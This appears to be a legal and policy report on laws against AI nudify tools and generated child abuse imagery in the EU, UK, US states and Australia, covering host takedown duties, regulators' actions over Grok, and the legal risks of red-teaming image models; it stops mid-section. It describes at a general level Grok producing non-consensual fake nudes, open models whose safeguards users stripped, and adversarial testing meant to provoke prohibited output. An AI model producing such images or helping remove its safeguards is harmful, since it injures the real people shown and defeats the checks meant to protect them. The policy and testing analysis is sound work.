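The regulation's preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that show none of these, or the swimwear pictures that made up much of the Grok episode. It also does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. The setting does not have to be realistic, so the ban would cover a convincing nude of a real woman on the moon. Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture is allowed, because it exposes nothing more.

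#### Adequate safeguards

The regulation gives examples of safeguards in its preamble but has no checklist. The examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abusive accounts and acting on complaints. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. The article is stricter and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The two standards are hard to reconcile because no filter catches everything. The article is the binding text, but regulators will probably interpret it in light of the preamble, because a literal reading would ban nearly every capable image generator.

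A supplier must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. How much it must do depends on how much control it has kept. A company that runs its model behind a website can track misuse and report it, while one that has published the model only has to do what is reasonable for that kind of release. A system intended to make nude pictures of real people can be lawful, but only if the supplier distributes it in a way that allows the supplier to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A box that the user ticks without any verification would be poor proof, because the person shown may know nothing about it.

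The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. For now, companies have to comply without final guidance.

#### Enforcement and fines

The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. Grok on X falls into both categories. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its records. These powers would give it evidence that a private claimant may wait years to see. It can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of fining it.

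According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the maximum fine is €35 million or, for a business, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms, so an app operator with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. That is a modest deterrent for the businesses the ban most plainly targets, though an order to withdraw the app would cost them more.

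National authorities deal with most of those businesses. While the ban was still pending, Tech Policy Press reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* that only eight of the 27 member states had designated an authority to enforce it. Those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws, and Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed them. In Luxembourg, regulators could act under data protection law but not under the AI Act.

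A second gap concerns websites that lead people to the tools. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify app. Such a page contains no AI system, so the ban does not obviously apply to whoever runs it. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission has started with the bigger routes to the apps, sending questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on 2 December.

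#### The revised directive

A separate European measure, a revision of the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, would add criminal offences. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to it in June 2026. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, the revision covers AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce child sexual abuse material. Prosecutors cannot use it yet, because the EU had not formally adopted it by 2 December and member states must write it into their own law after adoption.

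The directive would matter most for individuals. An authority that supervises products is unlikely to pursue someone who fine-tunes a model at home on pictures of a known victim, but the police probably would. The offence would not cover a general-purpose model, however weak its safeguards, because nobody designed or adapted it for abuse.

### Britain's two offences

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images", the statutory name for a nudify tool. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool to create such images. The prosecution does not have to prove what the defendant privately intended, so labelling an undressing app as a photo editor gives its operator little protection.

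Defendants are not guilty if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make such images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A director who agreed to or connived at a company's offence is also guilty. A service that unknowingly stores a customer's nudify tool commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly on finding out.

Section 72 of the same act covers generators of child sexual abuse images and is harsher. Possessing a generator is enough to commit the offence, which carries up to five years in prison. The images include pornographic drawings and cartoons as well as realistic pictures. A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator can plead that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but a person charged with making or adapting one cannot. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child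 sexual abuse material factsheet* lists Scotland as well as England and Wales among the places where the offence will apply.

In late July 2026 section 72 was not yet in force and had no commencement date, so the tool for making fake nudes of adults was illegal while the tool for making abuse images of children was not. The delay probably does limited damage, since making or possessing the images has been a crime for decades, but it leaves police unable to charge someone who has only the adapted model.

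### Minnesota and other states

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 bars any site or app from letting users generate realistic fake nudes of a real, identifiable person. The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps* describes it as the first outright state ban on nudification technology. The state House passed it by 132 votes to one and the Senate by 65 to none. A company that offers such a tool risks a $500,000 penalty each time someone unlawfully opens or downloads one of the pictures, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

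Texas already had a narrower law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which since January 2026 has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or illegal sexual deepfakes. No general-purpose model meets that test, and a nudify app might avoid it by also offering another function, such as removing backgrounds. Texas has a separate offence aimed at training data, and Wyoming has made it an offence to develop systems that generate abuse material. Such offences are well suited to prosecuting people who anonymously adapt models, because their work is finished before any victim sees a picture, but the police still have to find them.

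#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota in the last days of July, as Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, reported. It asked the federal court for an emergency order to stop the state enforcing the law against it from 1 August. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In August the company tried again, this time for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law until the case was over.

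On 4 September, Frank refused to suspend the law before trial. xAI had to show harm that a later victory could not repair, and he found that it had not. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he criticised the company for suing so late and weighed the financial and psychological harm to people in the images against it. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026), so his ruling gives little indication of whether the ban will survive.

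xAI's lawyers gave notice that they would appeal to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states. No ruling had been reported by early December. In February the same court had refused to suspend Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). That decision helps the state, but xAI has a better excuse. It waited less than three months after the governor signed the bill, and it sued before the law took effect.

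The law had some effect before any court examined it. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling.

### An image model and a nudify app under each law

| Law | What the ban depends on | General image model | Nudify app | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | Lawful with adequate safeguards | Banned unless it reliably obtains consent | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
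| Revised EU directive | Design or adaptation for CSAM | Outside | Covered only if designed or adapted for CSAM | Not formally adopted by 2 December 2026 |
| UK section 99 | Whether a reasonable person would think the tool was supplied for fake nudes | Normally outside | Crime, unless the operator took all reasonable steps against non-consensual use | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK section 72 | Making or adapting for child abuse images | Outside unless someone adapts it | Covered only if made or adapted for such images | Enacted, but not in force in late July 2026 |
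| Minnesota | Whether the service lets users make fake nudes | Covered if users can make them | Covered | In force since 1 August 2026; xAI is appealing over the injunction |
| Texas | Sole intent | Outside | Covered if it has no other purpose | In force since January 2026 |

Suppose the filters on a company's general image model stop 99% of attempts to undress a real person. If users make 10,000 attempts, the model produces 100 fake nudes. In England the company is probably safe, because a reasonable person would not regard the model as a nudify tool. Under the AI Act, a regulator would ask whether competitors' filters do better and whether the company closed the gaps once it knew of them. Under Minnesota's law, the penalties could reach $50 million if each image counts as one unlawful use. A judge could soften that result by deciding that a company does not "let" users do what it has seriously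 tried to stop, but relying on that interpretation would be a large risk.

The operator of a nudify app loses in almost every jurisdiction. The best defense is to prove consent, but the operator would have to check that the person in each photograph had agreed, which would drive away most of the app's intended customers.

Products between these two, such as a general model advertised with a "spicy mode", are harder to classify. The model has other uses, so Texas's sole-intent test would not cover it. But in England the advertising is one of the circumstances a reasonable person would consider, and under the AI Act it is evidence of intended purpose and foreseeability.

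The European foreseeability test deals best with this middle ground because it distinguishes careless companies, which escape liability under a purpose test, from careful ones, which can be punished under an output test. Its disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance how much care is enough.

### Speech, vagueness and open models

xAI calls the Minnesota law an overbroad ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression". It says the state could treat pictures of shirtless men, harmless swimwear images and satire as illegal, and offers as an example a generated picture of two well-known politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. It also calculates that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

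The state's main reply is that xAI is attacking the whole law before anyone has enforced it. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), xAI must therefore show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the company has effectively conceded that many applications are constitutional. A few awkward examples would not be enough to strike down the law, although xAI could raise them again if the state fined it over such a picture. Minnesota can also cite *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which its supreme court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, even under the most demanding First Amendment test. But that law punished the person who shared the picture, and a ban on a tool also affects users who would have made lawful pictures.

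The ban in the EU's AI Act also creates a problem for satire. It covers exposed buttocks and female breasts but would not cover shirtless men. An image counts as realistic if the body looks real, even if the situation is absurd, so a photorealistic picture of a politician in a sumo wrestler's loincloth could fall within the ban. The preamble describes the ban as closely tailored but contains no exception for satire. In practice the model's supplier would not be punished for one such picture, because its duty is to have adequate safeguards, but those safeguards would probably block satire as well as abuse.

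Against an American state, a company could also try Section 230, if it can show that it did not help to create the images.

Vagueness is a stronger objection in criminal law than in regulation. The AI Act's "reasonable and adequate" resembles the standard of care in ordinary negligence cases, which courts have long applied to new technology. The European standard will also rise as competitors' filters improve, so a company that complied last year may not comply now. In England, the defendant faces prison and has to prove that they took *all* reasonable steps, which most careful companies could not prove for every product. The reasonable-person test reduces this concern, since an ordinary image editor should never need the defence.

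xAI's own figures show how difficult adequacy will be to judge. TechSpot reports the company's claim to have suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. A regulator could treat that as proof that xAI corrects misuse, or as proof that tens of thousands of people got far enough to need suspending. It would have to know how many attempts the filters blocked and how quickly the company acted on the rest.

Open models are the hardest case, because their developers cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, warned in April that the European ban could go too far for open-source AI. It wanted protection for suppliers that take appropriate precautions and do not explicitly make such deepfakes easier. Its *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* adds that third parties who deliberately remove safeguards must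 be liable.

The final regulation largely meets this concern. A supplier is responsible only for output that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the corrections it must make depend on how it released the system. The regulation may even be too narrow, because the AI Act distinguishes a system from a model, and a model normally becomes a system only when somebody adds something such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only a model's weights can therefore argue that it has supplied no system. Britain's offences avoid this problem because they apply to any "thing", including information in electronic form, so they cover an adapted model file.

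Much will depend on what counts as a significant modification. Retraining a model from scratch on pornography surely does, but most people who misuse open models do no training. They download a small add-on that someone else has made and load it in a few minutes. If regulators decide that this is not a significant modification, the original developer would need safeguards that withstand add-ons it has never seen, and it is doubtful that any published model has them. If they decide that it is, the developer would not be liable, and the ban would have to be enforced against the add-on's maker and the site that distributes it.

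## What hosts of models and images must do

When the maker of an illegal add-on is anonymous, the site that distributes it may be the only party authorities can reach. But most takedown rules deal with images, and a model host usually has no copy of the image a victim complains about. The duties of model hosts are therefore newer and vaguer than those of the social networks and cloud storage services that hold finished images.

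### Model hosts

A model host knows little about most of its files. Hugging Face carries more than two million models, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, and most of them do one ordinary job such as translating text. The site's staff can check a file's description and sample pictures, but they cannot be sure what its weights produce without running the model, and running a suspected abuse model could itself be a crime. The host therefore depends on what the uploader wrote and on complaints. An add-on with an actress's name and nude samples is easy to judge, but one with a neutral name may attract no attention.

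Another difficulty is that an AI system can both "contain" content and be an open-ended tool (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). Hosts are used to removing a file for what it shows, but a model may have both lawful and criminal uses, so the host has to judge its purpose or decide how much misuse is too much. Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people avoided that judgement. Such a rule is easy to apply but also removes harmless models.

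#### Australia's rules

Australia has written rules specifically for these sites. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as a service whose purposes include making machine learning models available and that lets users upload them. The standard applies to foreign sites so far as they serve people in Australia. A model host must

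- have terms of use that require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of a model generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material,
- enforce those terms when it learns of a breach,
- remove such material from the site as soon as practicable after becoming aware of it,
- take appropriate action, such as limiting access, when it learns that people are using a hosted model to make such material, and
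- run systems that deter and disrupt this use.

The standard's definition of child sexual exploitation material includes pictures of a person who only appears to be a child, so wholly synthetic images count. If eSafety goes to court over a breach of the terms, the host has to produce evidence of what it did to enforce them.

Most of these duties begin only when the host becomes aware of a problem. The standard requires higher-risk image generators to look for known abuse material, test their models regularly and prevent illegal output. It does not impose those three duties on model hosts, even if a host lets visitors run a model on its site. Exempting hosts that run models is hard to justify, because they can see the requests and results just as a developer can.

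eSafety warned Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make abuse material, including images of real children and of abuse survivors. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require all account holders to reduce the risks of the models they upload. An Australian rule has thus changed the terms for uploaders everywhere. If the company does not enforce them, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Its announcement does not say how many models Hugging Face has removed, so the effect on the supply of such models is unclear.

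Some operators may not realise that their service is a model distribution platform. In correspondence, eSafety (2026) recommended that one service consider whether it was one. eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025), an industry code that deals with pornography and self-harm material, also has separate measures for these platforms.

#### General rules elsewhere

In the European Union, a site that stores users' models is a host under the Digital Services Act. The act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. People can therefore complain about a model through the same procedure they would use for a picture, provided the model or its distribution is illegal.

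American federal law has no rule requiring hosts to remove models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate pictures, so a woman could probably use it to have a sample image of herself removed from a model's page, but not a model trained on her face. The host also has a good Section 230 defence to most civil claims, because the uploader supplied the file.

#### Whether a model file can itself be illegal

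Britain has the clearest rule for hosts. Once ministers bring section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* into force, it will be illegal to possess or supply a model file that someone has adapted to create child sexual abuse images. A host commits no offence if the uploader was not acting under its control, the host did not know what the file was on arrival, and it removed the file promptly after finding out. The act sets no time limit in hours for removal. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that older legislation does not cover these fine-tuned models.

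In the United States, a prosecutor could try using the existing child pornography statutes. They define a visual depiction to include stored data that can be converted into a visual image, and a model trained on abuse photographs might hold some of them in that form. The argument would be persuasive only if the model reliably reproduced a particular photograph, since weights mostly record patterns from many pictures. English law has had similar wording about photographs since 1994, but Parliament still saw a need for a new offence.

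Judges in copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. Neither ruling concerned abuse material, but a court deciding whether a model "contains" a photograph would have to choose between the same two approaches.

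#### Models on a user's own device

Once a user has downloaded a model, the host can no longer control how it is used. The user's computer generates and saves pictures without contacting the site again, and deleting the listing only stops new downloads. The host has no record of what users ask the model to generate, so it cannot answer a complaint or help the police identify who made a picture.

The National Association of Attorneys General makes the same point about American reporting law, which depends on companies finding material on their own servers. It also cites researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, who found hundreds of instances where someone had explicitly removed an open model's safeguards. The Australian standard largely excludes pictures that users make with a hosted model and store elsewhere. This is realistic because the site never receives them.

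A host becomes involved again if the user posts the picture or returns for another add-on. If the user shares the picture on the dark web, which hides the location of servers, the police may be unable to find a host. If the user shares nothing, usually no one will discover the picture unless police search the device.

### Content hosts

#### Removal under the Take It Down Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a criminal offence and also requires online platforms to remove intimate images at the request of the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has enforced this rule since 19 May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*, the FTC regards social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming services as potentially covered. The act excludes email and broadband providers.

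The procedure has four steps:

1. The platform publishes a clear explanation of how to request removal.
2. The person shown, or someone they have authorised, sends a written request. A valid request has a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that they did not consent to its publication.
3. The platform removes the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request.
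4. Within the same 48 hours, the platform makes reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

The FTC also recommends practices that the act does not spell out. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a number and sending the victim updates. The National Law Review describes a letter in which the agency urged platforms to accept requests from people without accounts. This is useful because the person in a fake nude often has no account on the site where it appears.

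Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* explains that the FTC can detect violations easily. It can see from outside whether a platform has published the explanation, and a single complaint about an image that stayed up after a valid request is enough to establish a breach. To collect a civil penalty, the agency must also show that the platform knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. An unanswered request would usually be good evidence of that.

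The removal rule uses the same definition of an intimate image as the criminal offence, so it does not cover most of the swimwear pictures that Grok posted. It also requires platforms to look for identical copies but not altered ones, so a person whose image reappears with changes may have to send another request.

#### Notice and action in Europe

Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can report illegal content to a host, whether or not they appear in it. The notice should include the reasons the content is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. People who report child sexual abuse material may leave out their names. The host must confirm receipt, make a timely and objective decision, and tell the sender the result.

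The act sets no deadline in hours, although EU law requires hosts to remove terrorist content within one hour of an authority's order. Hosts are under pressure to respond because they can lose the hosting exemption if they ignore a notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis. This works well for an obvious abuse image but less well for a fake nude of an adult, because the host cannot tell from the picture whether the person consented.

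#### Britain's present and future duties

The Online Safety Act requires social networks and similar services to take proportionate measures to keep the most serious illegal content away from users, and to remove it swiftly once they know of it. This content includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. The law firm Katten's alert, *Ofcom’s Investigations Into AI Platforms*, explains that the act treats a generated image posted by a user like any other post.

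The Crime and Policing Act adds a 48-hour limit for intimate images. Under the clause described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the sender of a valid report identifies the image, gives contact details, and declares that the image is intimate, that it was shared without consent, and that they are the person shown or are acting for that person. The service must remove the image and anything "the same, or substantially the same", which would cover many of the altered versions that the American rule misses. Search engines must stop showing the image in their results.

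Ignoring an order from Ofcom, the British regulator, to remove such images will be a crime. Ministers can also set up a register of intimate images that services would have to block, with penalties of up to £3 million. The act lets ministers decide when the 48-hour duty starts, and Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom strengthens rules on non-consensual intimate images* reports that Ofcom planned to consult on it by the end of 2026.

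| Rule | Who can start the process | Time limit | Copies | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Person shown, or someone they authorise | 48 hours | Known identical copies | Enforced since 19 May 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone | No fixed hours; "timely" decision | No specific rule | In force |
| UK Online Safety Act | Anyone who alerts the service | No fixed hours; "swiftly" | No specific rule | Illegal content duties in force since 17 March 2025 |
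| UK Crime and Policing Act | Person shown, or someone acting for them | 48 hours | Same or substantially the same | Start date left to ministers |
| Australian removal notice for intimate images | eSafety, after a complaint | Normally 24 hours | Whatever the notice covers | In force |
| Australian standard for model hosts | Anyone who alerts the host | "As soon as practicable" | No specific rule | In force |

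#### One notice, step by step

Suppose the woman whose holiday photograph became a fake nude learns that the image is in a group chat on an American social network. At 9 a.m. on Monday, she sends the network a signed request with a link to the message, her contact details and a statement that she did not consent. The network has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to remove the image. It does not have to find out who made the image or which model they used, because the act covers both photographs and convincing fakes.

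The network deletes the picture and uses the picture's fingerprint to find identical uploads. On Thursday someone posts a version with a caption across it, and she has to send a second request, which starts another 48-hour deadline. Neither request removes the copies that members of the chat saved to their phones. If the chat is encrypted end to end, the network may be unable to find the picture, and the act has no express exception for that case.

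In France, a friend could have sent the notice for her without formal authorisation. The network would have had to assess the notice promptly and explain the picture's removal to the person who posted it. Under Britain's new duty, her first report would probably also cover the captioned version of the picture.

#### A false notice

Suppose an adult performer publishes a lawful nude picture of herself, and a former partner requests its removal in her name. The network has two days to notice the deception. It risks a fine of $53,088 if it wrongly refuses a genuine request, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Deleting the picture is therefore safer, even if the request looks doubtful. American copyright law lets an uploader send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does neither.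 The performer has to rely on the network's own appeals process.

When a platform removes a picture, the Digital Services Act entitles the person who posted it to a statement of reasons. That person can complain to the platform for at least six months and can then take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms must also suspend the handling of notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones. Small firms are exempt from these duties, except for the statement of reasons. These safeguards need not delay help for a real victim, because the picture can stay down while the person who posted it complains.

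Under the British duty, a service may refuse a report if it considers that the picture is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the sender is neither the person shown nor acting for them. The memorandum says ministers could require more evidence or further declarations if experience shows they are needed. Checking identity would catch the former partner, but it would also require a frightened victim to send identity documents to the site showing her picture.

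#### How fast hosts remove images

The best removal figures come from NCMEC. When its staff find a service hosting an explicit image of a child, they notify the company and keep sending notices until someone deals with it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 172,000 notices in 2025 and an average removal time of 2.6 days. That is about 14 hours longer than the 48-hour American limit for intimate images, which the FTC had not yet begun to enforce.

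Hosts probably respond more slowly to a private person than this average suggests. NCMEC's notices come from a well-known organisation whose staff have already reviewed the image, so a host has little reason to doubt them. The average also excludes notices that did not lead to removal, which NCMEC lists separately. However, some notices concern text or lawful pictures of identified victims, which a company may not be obliged to remove, and a few very slow hosts could raise the average. NCMEC does not give a separate time for generated images.

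NCMEC also runs a service called Take It Down, which is separate from the act. People who believe that someone is sharing a nude image of them from before they turned 18 can submit its digital fingerprint, which NCMEC passes to participating platforms. This saves a young person from writing to every site, but platforms take part voluntarily. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos.

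### Regulators and Grok

Authorities responding to the Grok episode have treated X mainly as a host and xAI as the maker of the images. The companies belong to the same corporate group, but different laws apply to them, and the proceedings have reached different stages.

| Authority | Company | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| 35 US attorneys general | xAI | Sent a joint letter in January 2026 |
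| California Attorney General | xAI | Demanded an end to the images on 16 January |
| European Commission | X | Investigation still undecided on 3 December |
| Ofcom | X | Narrowed its investigation on 14 October, with no provisional finding |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | X and xAI | Opened an investigation in February |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | X | Opened an inquiry in February |
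| French prosecutors | X | Searched its Paris offices in February |

In their letter, the attorneys general asked xAI to remove the content it had produced and suspend the users responsible. They also wanted proof that the new restrictions would reduce the number of fake images, not just limit the feature to paying customers. The letter was not binding, so its force depended on the threat of lawsuits. Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their own consumer laws.

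#### The European Commission

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X can breach that duty even if the hosting exemption protects it for individual posts, so the Commission's case does not depend on who created each image. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave a risky feature out of its reports by assigning it to a sister company.

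Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The team's size would help the Commission argue that X's precautions did not match the risk, though it does not prove a breach, since software does much of the checking.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches unrelated to Grok, and accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). That case took two years to reach a fine, and at the same pace a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

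#### Ofcom

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom then planned an audit in February and March using accounts its researchers controlled. This gave it a way to observe Grok's behaviour on X without relying on the company's description.

By October, Ofcom had found that under specific conditions unverified accounts could see some pornography that was behind age checks, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its questions about protecting children from harmful content and concentrated on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the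 most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

The investigation cannot cover xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that Ofcom has limited power over images that people make with standalone chatbots. The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users can communicate only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The Act does cover chatbots that can generate pornography, but chiefly through rules that keep children away from it. X's duties on illegal content therefore apply if the Grok account posts a fake nude on X, but may not apply if a user makes the same picture in Grok's own app and keeps it there.

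Osborne Clarke notes that the Crime and Policing Act now lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services and illegal generated content. Such an extension could make xAI responsible for preventing the image at the point of generation, where it has the most control.

#### Data protection

Data protection law already applies to the maker, because a fake nude of a real woman uses her personal data and the law covers any company that decides why and how to use that data. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, began its own investigation after Ofcom did. The privacy regulator can examine whether xAI had a lawful basis for altering someone's photograph and whether it built in safeguards, regardless of where the picture later appeared.

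Data protection law covers only real people. If someone uses the Grok app to make an abuse image of a child who does not exist, the image may contain no personal data. The British authorities then have to rely mainly on the criminal law, unless the user shares the image on a regulated service.

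## Testing a model and cleaning its training data within the law

The European ban requires safeguards that reliably prevent CSAM, and a developer cannot know whether its safeguards do that without testing them. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output to find and fix the fault. To learn whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email, a tester asks it for one. But if a tester asks for CSAM and the model generates it, the developer has an illegal image, and US federal law has no exception for research.

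### Why a successful test can be a crime

Suppose an employee of a California company sends 1,000 test requests to an unreleased image model. The model refuses 995 and produces five explicit pictures of children who do not exist. If the pictures are obscene, section 1466A applies to anyone who knowingly produced them, with a minimum sentence of five years. The employee hoped the model would refuse, but asked for the pictures and knew that some might appear. Emailing them to a colleague for review could count as distribution. *Stanley* protects possession only at home, and these files are on a company server.

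Federal law has a narrow defence for people who come across such images. It applies only if they possess fewer than three and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. It does not cover possession of five images, or production.

A good purpose does not excuse the tester. The lawyer in *Doe v. Boland* had to pay damages even though he only wanted courtroom exhibits. The obscenity test applies to the work, not the reason for making it, which weakens the argument that a picture made to check a safeguard has scientific value and is therefore not obscene. Few companies would want to be the first to try that argument on a jury. If a picture resembled a real child from the training data, the prosecution might not need to prove obscenity.

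No prosecutor is known to have charged a company's testers, and the chance of it is probably low. But individual employees would face prison if convicted, and the states have their own criminal laws, so a cautious legal department has reason to forbid the test.

After interviewing people about generated CSAM, the researchers Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu concluded that legal risk was hindering adversarial testing at mainstream model companies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that they carried out 52 interviews between mid-2024 and early 2025. The interviewees also included educators, police officers, legislators and victims, so the finding rests on fewer than 52 interviews, and it does not show how many companies held back.

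Later statements support the view that the law restricts testing. In November 2025 the British minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), by Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, acknowledges that legal limits still restrict what testing can reveal. Hanson was promoting an amendment, and the coalition's members would benefit from legal protection, but the American statutes support their claims.

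Independent researchers may also face objections from the company whose model they test. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies' rules forbid outsiders from bypassing the safeguards of products such as ChatGPT, and that violators can be suspended or sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

However, the legal risk of testing does not explain much of the Grok episode, because most of the pictures showed adults. xAI could lawfully have used photographs of consenting staff to test whether Grok would undress people. Pfefferkorn cited Grok in a *New York Times* essay as a reason to protect testers. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about the essay, supports protecting testers but doubts that xAI cares much about making its model safer.

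### What companies can test lawfully

A developer can test separately for adult sexual content and for depictions of children in ordinary scenes. A model that can produce both may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no CSAM, so the developer needs to add strong safeguards or train the next version without pornography. These tests measure the model's capabilities, but not how often the finished product's safeguards fail, which a regulator applying the AI Act would want to know.

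Another lawful test is to check whether the system refuses a prohibited request while the image generator is switched off, so that it produces no image even if it fails to refuse. This measures the first layer of protection directly, but it doesn't show what the model would have generated or whether a later check would have caught the image.

Both substitutes leave gaps, and even a lawful test can produce an illegal picture by accident. The Tech Coalition therefore advises companies to decide beforehand who will handle such a picture and how to report it. It has also written a standard form for reporting generated material to NCMEC, which companies can use to let police know when a picture came from a test and has no suspect or victim in the usual sense. Without that information, police could waste time looking for an offender when an employee produced the picture while doing their job.

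The coalition also warns against judging a model by its number of failures. In its example, 500 harmful outputs would be half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005 percent of 10 million. A company that tests harder will find more failures, and it may stop publishing results if every failure counts against it. The coalition represents industry, which benefits from this argument, but the arithmetic is right. Companies could address the problem by publishing the number of attempts and the testing method along with the failures.

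### Legal protection for testers

#### Britain

In November 2025, British ministers announced a plan to let selected organisations run tests that are otherwise illegal. They named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

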